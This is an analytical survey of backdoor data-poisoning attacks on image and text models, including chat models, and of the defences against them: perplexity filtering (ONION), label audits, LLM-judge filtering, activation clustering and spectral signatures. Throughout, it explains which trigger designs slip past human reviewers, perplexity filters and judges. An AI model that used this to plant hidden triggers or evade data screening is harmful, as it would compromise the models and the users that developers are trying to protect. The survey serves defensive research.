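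The trigger can also be fainter in the training data than when the attacker uses it. Turner and colleagues trained models with a barely visible pattern and then tested them with the full-strength one. Wherever the faint pattern had succeeded more than 20% of the time, the strong one almost always succeeded. Somebody inspecting the training pictures may be looking for something much fainter than what the attacker will use. But the faint pattern needed at least 300 poisoned pictures to work, and failed with 75.

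In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash kept the trigger out of the training data. A reviewer would see, for example, a normal-looking terrier labelled "terrier", but the researchers had altered the picture slightly so that the network's latent representation of it resembled that of a different object with the trigger on it. Training the network to classify the altered picture as a terrier tends to make it classify the triggered objects as terriers too. Saha and colleagues called the poisoned images almost impossible to find by manual inspection, but they did not test this on people.

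### What right labels cost

Saha and colleagues made the clearest comparison by running their attack and BadNets on the same task with the same number of poisoned pictures. The victim fine-tuned the last layer of an existing network to tell two kinds of object apart. The table gives the share of triggered pictures the model misclassified, which is the attack success rate because there are only two classes.

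| Poisoned pictures | Visible patch, wrong label | Hidden trigger, right label |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 44.5% | 39.5% |
| 100 | 57.6% | 56.3% |
| 200 | 73.0% | 70.0% |
| 400 | 77.7% | 78.6% |

Using correct labels barely weakened the attack here, but the setting strongly favoured the attacker, who knew which latent representation the victim would use, and fine-tuning left that representation unchanged. In a variant of the experiment, retraining three layers instead of one cut the success rate from 49.6% to 35.4%. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) reports that the attack fails on networks trained from scratch, and presents the first hidden-trigger attack that works on them.

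When a model is trained from scratch, the gap between ordinary attacks with wrong labels and those with right labels is large. *BAN* (2024) reported a 98.7% success rate for a patch with wrong labels on 1% of CIFAR-10. Nguyen and colleagues got 45.0% with right labels, the same poison rate and a patch on randomly chosen pictures. These figures come from separate papers with different training set-ups, but those differences are unlikely to explain a gap of more than fifty points. Wrong labels do not guarantee success. *Boosting Backdoor Attack with A Learnable Poisoning Sample Selection Strategy* (2023) reported only 60.5% for the patch with wrong labels at about the same poison rate on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes.

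Clean-label results also vary a lot between laboratories. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) reports that, with 10% of the target class poisoned, a wave pattern succeeded 48.2% of the time and Turner and colleagues' attack 1.8%, so its experiments poisoned 50% of the class. Turner and colleagues had reported much higher success rates for their attack with 1.5% of the class poisoned. Data augmentation may explain part of the difference, because they found that it made a patch in one corner nearly useless.

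Newer attacks have narrowed the gap. *Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) replaced the arbitrary patch with a computed pattern that resembles features of the target class, so the model can learn both the trigger and the picture's real content instead of relying on one or the other. With 0.05% of Tiny-ImageNet poisoned, the model assigned 85.8% of test pictures containing the trigger to the target class, compared with 1.7% for earlier clean-label attacks.

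A table in *The Eminence in Shadow* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) seems to reverse the comparison between attacks that change labels and attacks that keep them correct. It lists the poison rate each attack needs for a success rate above 90%, and gives 7% for BadNets, which changes labels, but only 0.40% for Turner and colleagues' attack, which doesn't. The BadNets figure is hard to reconcile with *BAN*, which reports 98.7% success at a poison rate of 1%. The table also marks WaNet as clean-label, although Nguyen and Tran changed the labels. It is therefore weak evidence that an attacker can keep labels correct without poisoning more of the data.

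### A test that people failed

*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (Xiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest published evidence that people can miss poisoned images. It considers the case where developers enlarge a small dataset with images from a generator. The attack introduces the trigger while the generator is forming the image, rather than adding it to the finished image, and leaves the labels correct.

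Twenty people who had been briefed on what triggers tend to look like tried to pick the one poisoned picture from groups of five. There were 200 groups for each of three datasets. Guessing gives the wrong picture 80% of the time. The participants were wrong 80.8% of the time on a small version of CIFAR-10, 80.4% on ten classes of larger photographs and 79.5% on pictures of cars, an average of 80.2%.

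Suppose a participant really spots the poisoned picture in a share $q$ of the groups and guesses in the rest. The expected miss rate is

$$0.8\,(1 - q)$$

The average result implies a $q$ of about zero. If every participant judged all 200 groups, the sampling error on each dataset is about 1.2 percentage points either way, so the car result is compatible with a $q$ of up to roughly 2%. WaNet's participants answered 72% of questions correctly, far more than the 50% expected from guessing. The two tests' error rates, 80% and 28%, are not comparable because the tests asked different questions.

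Xiang and colleagues reported results only for their own trigger, while Nguyen and Tran's participants also judged patches and wave patterns and caught nearly all of them. Without a visible trigger for comparison, a score at chance could mean that the trigger was invisible or that the participants were bored with the car images.

Twenty people are also a small group, and specialists who inspect images for a living might do better. The participants judged by eye, five pictures at a time. Unlike a program, they could not sort a whole class by some measured property or notice that the same slight oddity recurs in a fifth of its pictures. The result may not apply to ordinary photographs either. Xiang and colleagues point out that the flaws in generated pictures make triggers harder to identify.

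The attack's success also varied by dataset. With 20% of the target class poisoned, it succeeded 98.3% of the time on the small CIFAR-10 set and 39.9% on the car dataset, which has 196 classes. When Xiang and colleagues ran a program that redraws training pictures to remove triggers, the CIFAR-10 figure fell to 78.3%. A defender can therefore weaken a trigger that nobody has seen, although this attack still usually succeeded.

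### Untouched pictures with changed labels

Developers often pay outsiders to label images, and those outsiders can plant a backdoor by changing only the labels. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) describes a method called FLIP, which chooses false labels that push training in the same direction as ordinary poisoned images would, without the trigger ever appearing in the data. Changing 2% of the labels in CIFAR-10 gave an attack success rate of 99.4% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 points.

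A reviewer of such a dataset would see genuine photographs, some with the wrong label. The drop in accuracy is another clue, and it tends to grow with the number of false labels. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, set out to reduce it. Their program looks for a property that some pictures already have and that has nothing to do with their class, such as a certain background colour. The attacker gives the pictures with the most of it a false label, and the model learns to link the property to that label. In use, a generator adds the property to any picture. (Whether a defender can tell such a trigger from an ordinary feature is a separate problem.)

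Averaged over six datasets, the attack succeeded 92.1% of the time with 0.5% of the data poisoned and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. The baseline succeeded 50.9% of the time with 10% poisoned and lowered accuracy by 8.6 points. The average includes several datasets on which the older methods fail, so it understates how well they work on easy data. Xu and colleagues also found that FLIP was very sensitive to whether the attacker had guessed the victim's type of network.

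A poison rate of 0.5% would still mean 250 false labels in a dataset the size of CIFAR-10. Somebody who checked 100 random examples would have a 39% chance of finding at least one. They might well take it for an honest mistake, but checking more examples would reveal many with the same false label, and perhaps the same background. Xu and colleagues did not test whether people relabelling the pictures would notice.

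CleanLab, a widely used program that flags examples whose labels a model assigns low probability, failed when tested. The model had been trained on the poisoned data, so it had learned the attacker's rule and assigned high probability to the false labels.

Dey and Islam tested this explanation on FLIP with 3% of CIFAR-10's labels changed. Their audit finds the $k$ pictures most similar to picture $i$, a set $N_i$, and computes the share of them that have a different label:

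$$d_i = \frac{\left|\{\, j \in N_i : y_j \neq y_i \,\}\right|}{k}$$

Here $y_i$ is the label in the dataset, whether or not it is correct. A horse labelled "cat" should have mostly horses around it and so a high score. The same formula was tested three times on an attack that makes the model call dogs cats, with only the network that measured similarity changed. The results are AUROC values, the probability that a random false label scores higher than a random true one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

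| Network that measures similarity | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Trained on the poisoned labels | 0.546 |
| Public image model that never saw the dataset's labels | 0.967 |
| Trained on the true labels (for comparison only) | 0.995 |

The audit was very good with an independent network but nearly useless with the poisoned one. A related audit uses the public model's representations to compare each picture with the average of every class. In an attack that made the network classify trucks as deer, deleting the 6% of examples the audit ranked most suspicious and retraining removed the backdoor. For three pairs of classes that look more alike, such as dogs and cats, about a quarter of the attack survived. An attacker can choose dogs that look like cats, which are harder to detect than a truck labelled "deer".

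A better detection score did not always mean a safer model. Confident Learning, the method behind CleanLab, had a higher AUROC than the class-average audit on two of the four pairs, but on dogs and cats the attack succeeded 2.6 times as often after retraining as it did with the class-average audit. The class-average audit was the first to fail when Dey and Islam gave the attacker the defender's scoring program. They did not test their audits on Xu and colleagues' attack, which uses fewer false labels. A model that never saw those labels should still group a mislabelled horse with other horses, but with 0.5% of the labels false instead of 3%, a larger share of the examples it flags would be clean.

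## Backdoors hidden in natural-looking text

An attacker who alters a picture can change thousands of pixel values by amounts too small to see. Text doesn't allow this, because any change adds, removes or replaces at least one whole character, which a careful reader can notice. (Some Unicode characters have no width, so readers can't see them, but a program that lists the characters in a file finds them at once.) Hiding a trigger in text therefore mostly means making the altered text sound like something a person would have written.

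This gives the defender one advantage, because a program can estimate how natural a text sounds from the text alone, while computing the pixel distance of an altered picture requires the original.

### What gives each kind of trigger away

The simplest text trigger is a rare word, such as a meaningless pair of letters inserted into a film review. It is the text counterpart of the BadNets patch. Ordinary users almost never type it, but it interrupts the sentence, so both people and programs can detect it.

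A whole sentence is a less conspicuous trigger. A remark about going to the cinema fits into most film reviews, so no single review looks odd. The weaknesses are that the same remark appears in every poisoned review and that honest reviewers write similar things.

Other attacks use a program to rewrite the whole text, so that the trigger is a particular sentence structure (syntax) or a style, such as that of poetry or the Bible. This leaves no fixed word or phrase to search for. But the rewriting often damages the meaning, and the text may then no longer fit its label.

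The last kind is an ordinary string that people use anyway, like the one in Hu and colleagues' agent experiments. The string itself isn't suspicious, so a defender would have to notice that it keeps occurring with the same unusual answer, or wait for a user to activate the backdoor by chance.

Cui, Yuan and colleagues, in *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning*, measured how the first three kinds change short film reviews. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. The last column is a program's estimate of how much of the meaning is kept, where 100 means all of it.

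| Trigger | Change in perplexity | Change in grammar errors per text | Similarity to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | +413 | +0.74 | 93.0 |
| Added sentence | −142 | +0.04 | 83.8 |
| Syntax | −167 | +0.71 | 66.5 |
| Style | +228 | −2.61 | 59.4 |

The rare word preserves the meaning best but is the easiest to detect by perplexity. The added sentence and the new syntax give the reviews lower perplexity than the originals. This is plausible because reviews in this dataset average 19 words and are often quirky fragments, so a plain sentence lowers the average perplexity. The style trigger removes grammar errors but raises perplexity, so the two measures of fluency give conflicting results.

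### How a perplexity filter works

A language model gives each word in a text a probability, based on the words before it. For a text $T$ of $m$ words, perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(T) = \left( \prod_{i=1}^{m} p(w_i \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1}) \right)^{-1/m}$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the model's prediction of each word was, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely words.

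Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, turned this into a defence that works on inputs at inference. Their program computes the perplexity $p_0$ of the whole text with GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. It then deletes one word at a time and computes the perplexity $p_i$ of what remains. The suspicion score of word $i$ is

$$f_i = p_0 - p_i$$

A high score means the text is much more natural without the word. ONION removes every word whose score exceeds a threshold and passes the rest to the model.

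Take the sentence "The soup was plinth very good", with invented probabilities:

| Text | The | soup | was | plinth | very | good | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 192 |
| Without "plinth" | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.2 | – | 0.05 | 0.1 | 16 |
| Without "very" | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.000001 | – | 0.001 | 347 |

"Plinth" scores 192 − 16 = 176. Deleting it lowers the perplexity because the word is improbable and makes the next word harder to predict. "Very" scores 192 − 347 = −155, because deleting it leaves "plinth" in a shorter text, where it has more weight in the average. With any threshold between those two scores, ONION would delete "plinth" and keep "very".

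Real scores overlap more. In one harmless review that Qi and colleagues print, the word "soccer" scored 86.90, while a meaningless trigger word in another review scored 86.88, so no single threshold could keep "soccer" and remove the trigger.

On film reviews with a rare-word trigger, ONION removed the trigger from 76% of the poisoned texts. Only 56% of the words it removed from those texts were triggers, and it also removed an average of 0.63 words from each clean review. These mistakes did little harm, since most of the wrongly removed words were rare ones that the classifier didn't need. The attack succeeded on every poisoned text that kept its trigger and on 18% of those from which ONION removed it. Some of that 18% is probably ordinary error, because the classifier also misclassified 9% of clean reviews.

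Across all of Qi and colleagues' tests, ONION lowered the attack success rate by 56 points on average and clean accuracy by about one point. It worked less well against whole sentences. With the same classifier and reviews, it lowered the attack success rate by 60 points when the trigger was the rare word and by 24 when it was a fixed sentence. *RAP* (2021), which proposes a rival defence, explains that inserting a natural sentence hardly changes the perplexity, and deleting one of its words doesn't restore the original level. Qi and colleagues expected ONION to work less well against triggers based on syntax, word substitution or sentences written to fit their context.

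*When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) reports that some attacks on recent language models also survive ONION filtering. In a news-classification task, one attack still succeeded 26% to 50% of the time after filtering, depending on the model, and two others succeeded 98% to 100% of the time.

### Why deleting a rare word helps

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, proved a theorem about the deletion step. It assumes a simple language model that predicts each word only from the one before it, using counts from a training corpus of $N$ words. Let $\hat{T}$ be the text without word $w_j$, let $\mathrm{TF}(w_j)$ be that word's frequency in the corpus, and let $p(w_{j-1}, w_{j+1})$ be the frequency with which its two neighbours occur side by side. Then

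$$\mathrm{PPL}(\hat{T}) \le C \left[ \frac{\mathrm{TF}(w_j)}{p(w_{j-1}, w_{j+1})} \right]^{\frac{1}{m-1}} \mathrm{PPL}(T)^{\frac{m}{m-1}}, \qquad C = \left( \frac{N}{N-1} \right)^{\frac{2}{m-1}}$$

If the deleted word is rare and its neighbours often occur together, the remaining text can't have a high perplexity. The proof uses the fact that a pair of words can't occur more often than either word in it. Both pairs containing the rare word therefore have low probabilities, and deleting the word replaces them with one common pair.

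$C$ is almost exactly 1 for a large corpus. Rearranging the inequality then shows that perplexity is certain to fall whenever

$$\mathrm{TF}(w_j) \times \mathrm{PPL}(T) < p(w_{j-1}, w_{j+1})$$

Suppose "plinth" makes up one word in 100 million and "was very" one word pair in 10,000. The left side is about 0.000002 and the right side is 0.0001, so deleting "plinth" must lower the perplexity. The theorem bounds the new perplexity at 87, and in the example it was 16.

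Yang and colleagues also take the theorem to imply that deleting a normal word changes little. That is true in practice but doesn't follow from the theorem, which gives only an upper limit on perplexity after the deletion. For a common word, this limit is usually above the original perplexity, so the theorem doesn't show whether deleting the word raises or lowers perplexity.

### Found by the operator or set off by the users

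Yang and colleagues then proposed two measures of stealth, one for the people who run a system and one for its users.

The first is the detection success rate. A program deletes each word of a poisoned text in turn, ranks the words by the perplexity of the remaining text, and flags the 10% of words whose deletion leaves the lowest perplexity. Unlike ONION, this needs no threshold tuned on clean data. Detection succeeds if the trigger word is flagged or, when the trigger is a sentence, if more than half of its words are flagged.

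The second is the false triggered rate. For a fragment $S$ that is not the full trigger, it is the share of texts with other labels that the backdoored model $f$ assigns to the target label $y_T$ once they contain $S$:

$$\mathrm{FTR}(S) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}\{f(x + S) = y_T,\; y \neq y_T\}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}\{y \neq y_T\}\right]}$$

The rate for a full trigger is the average over fragments that people might plausibly write. Yang and colleagues used five fragments per trigger and inserted them into test texts, because too few texts already contained them.

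Their clearest demonstration used film reviews. The trigger was a sentence about having watched the film with friends at a nearby cinema the previous weekend. They trained a classifier on reviews that included this sentence, then tested it with parts of the sentence.

| What the review contains | Backdoored model | Clean model |
|---|---|---|
| The full sentence | 95.97% | 6.21% |
| Only that the writer watched it with friends | 94.41% | 6.90% |
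| Only that the writer watched it last weekend | 92.65% | 6.70% |
| Only that the writer watched it at a nearby cinema | 39.59% | 5.77% |

The percentages are the share of reviews to which the model gave the attacker's label. Two of the fragments worked almost as well as the whole sentence, although no poisoned review had contained either one without the rest of the sentence. Yang and colleagues found that the model gave weight to words throughout the trigger sentence when making its decision, so part of the sentence was often enough to activate the backdoor. The model's accuracy on clean reviews was 93.41%, compared with 93.46% without the backdoor.

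The same conflict appeared on all five datasets.

| Dataset | Rare word: detection success rate | Sentence: detection success rate | Sentence: false triggered rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 99.96% | 0.04% | 63.85% |
| Amazon reviews | 99.48% | 0.02% | 55.23% |
| Yelp reviews | 98.28% | 0.01% | 72.02% |
| Abusive tweets | 69.60% | 0.00% | 88.00% |
| Toxic comments | 70.36% | 1.16% | 99.23% |

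The operator can find a trigger that is a rare word, while users set off a trigger that is a sentence by accident. Rare-word triggers were harder to find in the last two datasets because the insults and misspellings there are also rare words.

Both measures make the conflict look sharper than it is. The deletion test flags a tenth of the words in every text, clean or poisoned. An average IMDB review has about 230 words, so a detection success rate of 99.96% means that the trigger is nearly always among about 23 flagged words. A reviewer would still have to work out which one it is, and just as many words would be flagged in a clean review. When the trigger is a sentence, the test can be impossible to pass. The average tweet has 17 words, so with a ten-word trigger added, the program flags about three words and would need to flag six. The 0.00% for tweets is therefore weak evidence of how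 natural the sentence was.

The false triggered rate applies only to texts that contain a fragment of the trigger. If one negative film review in 1,000 contained one, the backdoor would cause about six in 10,000 to get the wrong label. The classifier gets about 650 in 10,000 wrong anyway. Users would have trouble telling these few extra errors from the others, although Yang and colleagues expect them to expose such a backdoor easily. Users are more likely to expose a backdoor that causes striking misbehaviour, such as a sudden insult from a chatbot.

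The conflict can also be avoided. Yang and colleagues' own attack scored low on both measures, with detection success rates below 7% and false triggered rates of 4% to 10%. However, their attacker trains the model and edits its internal representation of particular words, which someone who only supplies data can't do. In one of three tests, further training on clean data cut the attack's success rate to 40%.

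False triggering also affects backdoors in modern chat models. Hughes and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion weights to have a backdoor triggered by Joe Biden's name. The names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated it, up to 97% of the time. The model had apparently learned a trigger closer to "American president" than to Biden's name alone. This makes the backdoor easier to discover by accident, but it also makes the exact trigger harder for a defender to identify.

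### How much of the success is the backdoor's

Syntax and style triggers seem to avoid the conflict, since they leave no odd word for a filter to catch and no fixed phrase for users to repeat. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, argue that researchers have overstated how well these triggers work, because the attack success rate counts every triggered text that gets the attacker's label, including those that a model without a backdoor would also get wrong.

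Their corrected measure, the attack success rate difference, subtracts those errors. They train one model $f_p$ on the poisoned data and another, $f_c$, on clean data, and give both the same triggered test texts $T_p$:

$$\mathrm{ASRD} = \left| \mathrm{ASR}(f_p, T_p) - \mathrm{ASR}(f_c, T_p) \right|$$

These are some of their results for BERT, a standard text classifier:

| Trigger and task | Clean model | Poisoned model | Difference |
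|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word, film reviews | 8.9% | 100% | 91.1 |
| Syntax, film reviews | 25.5% | 98.2% | 72.7 |
| Syntax, offensive language | 3.8% | 99.2% | 95.4 |
| Syntax, news topics | 6.0% | 94.1% | 88.1 |
| Poetic style, film reviews | 79.5% | 93.4% | 13.9 |
| Poetic style, hate speech | 88.6% | 90.0% | 1.5 |
| Poetic style, news topics | 82.3% | 95.6% | 13.4 |

The objection is strong for style triggers. Across four styles, three tasks and three classifiers, clean models assigned the attacker's label to 79–91% of restyled texts. On hate speech, the backdoor added almost nothing to this rate. Cleaning the training data would not prevent these errors, because clean models make them too.

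The objection mostly fails for syntactic triggers. Outside film reviews, clean models made the same error on only 4% to 6% of the texts, so nearly all of the attack's success came from the poisoned data. On film reviews, the clean model's errors equalled a quarter of the attack's success for BERT and half for an older type of network. Shen and colleagues' general conclusion that the trigger is not the main reason such attacks succeed is therefore too broad.

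Shen and colleagues give two reasons why clean models fail on restyled text. Some of the text is too unlike the training data (about 21% of the film reviews rewritten as poetry were outliers by perplexity), and the rewriting sometimes reverses the meaning, which makes the attacker's label correct. Neither reason seems enough to explain the news figures. With four topics, a classifier choosing at random should pick the attacker's topic about a quarter of the time, not 82%. Something in the rewriting or the test must favour that topic, but they don't identify it.

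Subtracting the clean model's error rate can also understate a backdoor's effect. On poetic film reviews, the clean model already gets 79.5% of the texts wrong, so the difference can't exceed 20.5 points, however strong the backdoor is. The measured difference was 13.9 points, which means the poisoned model changed its answer on about two-thirds of the texts that the clean model got right, assuming it still got the others wrong. On hate speech, the same calculation gives 13%. Reporting both success rates, as in the table, is more informative than reporting only the difference or only the poisoned rate.

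Shen and colleagues also report that ONION failed against both kinds of trigger. It probably did, but their figures are weak evidence, because the differences they list for ONION match those without any defence to two decimal places in almost every row. Their own defence destroys sentence structure during training by shuffling the words of each text and blending the latent representations of pairs of texts. It reduced the difference for syntax triggers from between 45 and 95 points to between 16 and 28, with little loss of clean accuracy. This reduction is further evidence that the models had learned the syntax as a trigger.

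### Poison that reads better than clean data

Perplexity filters rely on poisoned text being less natural than clean text. Language models undermine this because they now write fluent prose. In an early example, *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023) found that poisoned texts rewritten by a language model generally had lower perplexity and fewer grammar errors than the original data. Rewriting news in a youth-slang style was an exception and raised both.

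Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, tested two filters on poisoned data. Developers have a reason to use this data because it also raises a model's score on a public benchmark. The tasks were answering multiple-choice questions, classifying the sentiment of tweets, and answering open questions that a model might wrongly refuse. The trigger was a way of formatting the answer options in the first task and a topic in the other two.

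The results are given as AUROC, which here is the probability that a random poisoned example scores higher than a random clean one. Suppose two poisoned texts have perplexities of 20 and 60, and two clean ones have 30 and 90. The poisoned text scores higher in only one of the four possible pairs (60 against 30), so the AUROC is 0.25. Guessing would give 0.5. An AUROC well below that means the score still separates the groups, but poisoned examples tend to score lower than clean ones.

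| Task | Median perplexity, clean | Median perplexity, poisoned | AUROC | Poison caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 24.65 | 20.70 | 0.414 | 2.8% |
| Tweet sentiment | 233.11 | 59.01 | 0.098 | 0% |
| Open questions | 92.39 | 34.76 | 0.084 | 0% |

The last column shows results when the filter may wrongly flag at most 5% of the clean examples. Flagging 5% of all examples at random would have caught about 5% of the poisoned ones, so the filter did worse than guessing on all three tasks.

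Wu and colleagues' second filter ranked examples by loss, which is high when the model assigns the given answer a low probability. They measured the loss after two passes of training on the poisoned data. The AUROC was 0.029 for the multiple-choice questions and 0.000 for the other two tasks, so nearly every poisoned example had a lower loss than nearly every clean one. The model had already learned the attacker's rule, which is also why CleanLab failed on mislabelled pictures.

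Wu and colleagues point out that flagging *low* scores instead of high ones might help. This turns an AUROC of $a$ into $1 - a$, which gives 0.586, 0.902 and 0.916 for perplexity, and 0.971, 1.000 and 1.000 for loss. Low loss therefore distinguished the poison almost perfectly.

The reversed perplexity scores, though, are less promising than they look. When the trigger was a topic, the attacker changed only the answer and not the input text, so perplexity can't have detected tampering with the text. The low values must come from the kind of text involved. Tweets about artificial intelligence, the trigger topic, may be more conventional than other tweets, and a reversed filter would remove clean tweets on that topic too. To separate the effect of poisoning from the effect of topic, Wu and colleagues would have had to compare the poisoned texts with clean ones on the same topic. The attacker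 altered the input only in the multiple-choice task, where the reversed score is close to chance.

The low loss is harder to explain away, because a repeated rule such as "this topic is always negative" is easy to learn. But the defender has to train on the poison to see the low loss, and clean examples with predictable answers will have it too. Wu and colleagues compared equal numbers of clean and poisoned examples and ran each configuration once. In practice, poison is much rarer, so most of the flagged examples could be clean, as with the warped pictures.

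A defender also doesn't know in advance whether poisoned text will have unusually high or low perplexity. Rare words raise perplexity, but the BenchDoor poison had lower perplexity than the clean data. To flag both extremes without raising more false alarms, the defender has to set a stricter threshold for each, and will catch less of either kind of poison.

### Filters and judges on crowdsourced data

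Developers who collect fine-tuning data from the public could use other filters, including a language model that judges each contribution. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) tested four such filters on a set of 5,040 ordinary mathematics examples and 100 poisoned ones. The poisoned examples were meant to make the finished model reveal other contributors' questions. This is not a typical backdoor, but the filters had the same task of finding a few readable, on-topic poisoned examples among thousands.

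Three of the filters were anomaly detectors, programs that learn what normal text looks like and flag what deviates from it. Furukawa and Oprea set them to flag 2% of the data and ran each on the instructions, on the responses and on both together. The fourth was a language model that judged whether each example suited the task, answered the question, was safe and respected confidentiality. The results include precision, the share of flagged examples that were poisoned, and recall, the share of poisoned examples that the filter flagged. The F1 score combines them:

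$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

| Filter | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best anomaly detector, on responses | 0.369 | 0.388 | 0.378 |
| Same detector, on instructions and responses together | 0.136 | 0.143 | 0.139 |
| Same detector, on instructions | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Language-model judge | 0.017 | 0.041 | 0.024 |

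Five of the ten tests found no poison. The best detector did far better than chance, but it missed three-fifths of the poison and worked only when it was applied to the right part of each example, which a defender would have had to guess.

The judge did no better than chance. About 1.9% of the examples were poisoned, so picking at random would have given a precision of 0.019, slightly above the judge's 0.017. The judge's criteria help to explain this. The poisoned examples were relevant, harmless and properly answered, so a reader checking whether each example is good would accept them.

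The test may understate how much a defender could detect. Furukawa and Oprea removed duplicate texts before running the anomaly detectors, so those detectors couldn't use repetition as a clue. The judge saw one example at a time and couldn't notice that a hundred contributions followed the same pattern.

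## Statistical traces that poisoned data leaves during training

A poisoned example can get past a human reader, a label check and a perplexity filter and still stand out once a model has trained on it. If a small patch makes the model call a plane a "bird", the model's latent representations of all pictures with the patch tend to contain a strong signal for it. A defender who doesn't know what the trigger looks like may still notice that some of the pictures labeled "bird" share a signal that the others lack.

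Poisoned examples can be much easier to detect in a trained network's internal representations than in the raw data. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, poisoned 10% of each class of handwritten digits, then tried to separate the poisoned digits from the clean ones by sorting them into two groups. They put 58.6% of the examples in the right group using raw pixels and 99.97% using the network's latent representations. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, found a similar difference on CIFAR-10. Their detector found nothing in the pixels but worked on many of the network's later layers.

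The defender has to train twice, first on the untrusted data to get a model used only for inspection, and again after removing the suspicious examples.

### Splitting each class in two

Chen and colleagues' method, activation clustering, has five steps:

1. Train a network on the untrusted data.
2. Run every training example through it and record the latent representation in the last hidden layer.
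3. Sort the representations by class and compress each one to about ten numbers.
4. Split each class into two groups with k-means, a program that places two centres so that the examples are, in total squared distance, as close as possible to the nearer one.
5. Decide whether either group is poison.

The last step is necessary because k-means always returns two groups, even for a clean class. Chen and colleagues tried three tests, the first of which compares the sizes of the two groups. Clean classes tended to split fairly evenly, while a class with 15% poison split 85 to 15. But one clean class split 70 to 30 and one heavily poisoned class 71 to 29, so those two could not be distinguished by size. The second test, the silhouette score, measures how much closer examples are to their own group than to the other. It was higher for most poisoned classes, but one class of traffic signs scored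 0.09 with and without poison.

The third test was the most reliable. The defender trains a new network without the suspicious group and has it classify that group. The new network mostly gives clean examples the label they already had, but it tends to classify stop signs falsely labelled "speed limit" as stop signs. The test gave the right answer for every class Chen and colleagues tried, but it required yet more training.

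Activation clustering can also reveal the trigger. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues added a made-up signature to positive film reviews and labelled them negative. The method found all the altered reviews, and a list of typical words in the smaller cluster included the signature, along with "good" and "fun", which are unusual in negative reviews.

The method assumes that the poison is a minority of its class, but also that it is numerous and distant enough to get a centre of its own. A rough calculation shows how these two requirements interact. Let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned share of the class, $\Delta$ the distance between the average clean and the average poisoned representation, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the clean examples in any direction. Giving the poison its own centre lowers the average squared distance by $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta^2$. Cutting a bell-shaped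 cloud of clean examples in half lowers it by about $0.64\sigma^2$. So k-means will prefer to isolate the poison only if, approximately,

$$\Delta > \frac{0.8\,\sigma}{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}$$

The gap has to be about $2.5\sigma$ when 10% of the class is poisoned and $8\sigma$ when 1% is. In their main tests, Chen and colleagues poisoned 10% to 33% of the class.

### Finding the direction the poison shares

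Tran and colleagues' spectral signatures method finds the direction in which a class's representations vary most, on the assumption that a shared trigger signal spreads them along one direction. The examples do not need to fall into two distinct groups for the method to work.

Take the $n$ training examples with a given label and write $R(x_i)$ for the representation of example $x_i$. The program computes their average $\hat{R}$, subtracts it from each representation, and finds the unit vector $v$ along which the results vary most (the top right singular vector of the matrix that has them as rows). Each example's outlier score is its squared distance from the average along that direction:

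$$\tau_i = \left( (R(x_i) - \hat{R}) \cdot v \right)^2$$

The defender supplies an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples. The program removes 1.5 times that many examples from each class, starting with the highest scores, and the defender then retrains the model from scratch.

Here is an invented class of ten images with representations of only two numbers each. Two of the clean images are unusual birds.

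| Image | Representation | Minus the average (5, 5) | Squared distance from average | Outlier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (5, 5) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Clean | (5, 4) | (0, −1) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Clean | (4, 5) | (−1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Clean | (4, 3) | (−1, −2) | 5 | 4.5 |
| Clean | (3, 4) | (−2, −1) | 5 | 4.5 |
| Clean | (3, 3) | (−2, −2) | 8 | 8 |
| Clean, unusual | (8, 0) | (3, −5) | 34 | 2 |
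| Clean, unusual | (0, 8) | (−5, 3) | 34 | 2 |
| Poisoned | (10, 8) | (5, 3) | 34 | 32 |
| Poisoned | (8, 10) | (3, 5) | 34 | 32 |

The images vary most along the diagonal $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, where their squared distances from the average add up to 86, compared with 70 at right angles to it. The first poisoned image scores $(5 + 3)^2/2 = 32$. If the defender expects two poisoned images, the program removes three images, the two poisoned ones and the clean one at (3, 3). Distance from the average alone would not have distinguished the poisoned images from the unusual birds, which are exactly as far out. Tran and colleagues saw the same problem in real data, where the lengths of clean and poisoned representations overlapped substantially but the scores separated clearly.

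Tran and colleagues also proved when this must work. Suppose that neither the clean nor the poisoned examples vary by more than $\sigma^2$ in any direction, and that their averages $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ satisfy

$$\|\mu_D - \mu_W\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

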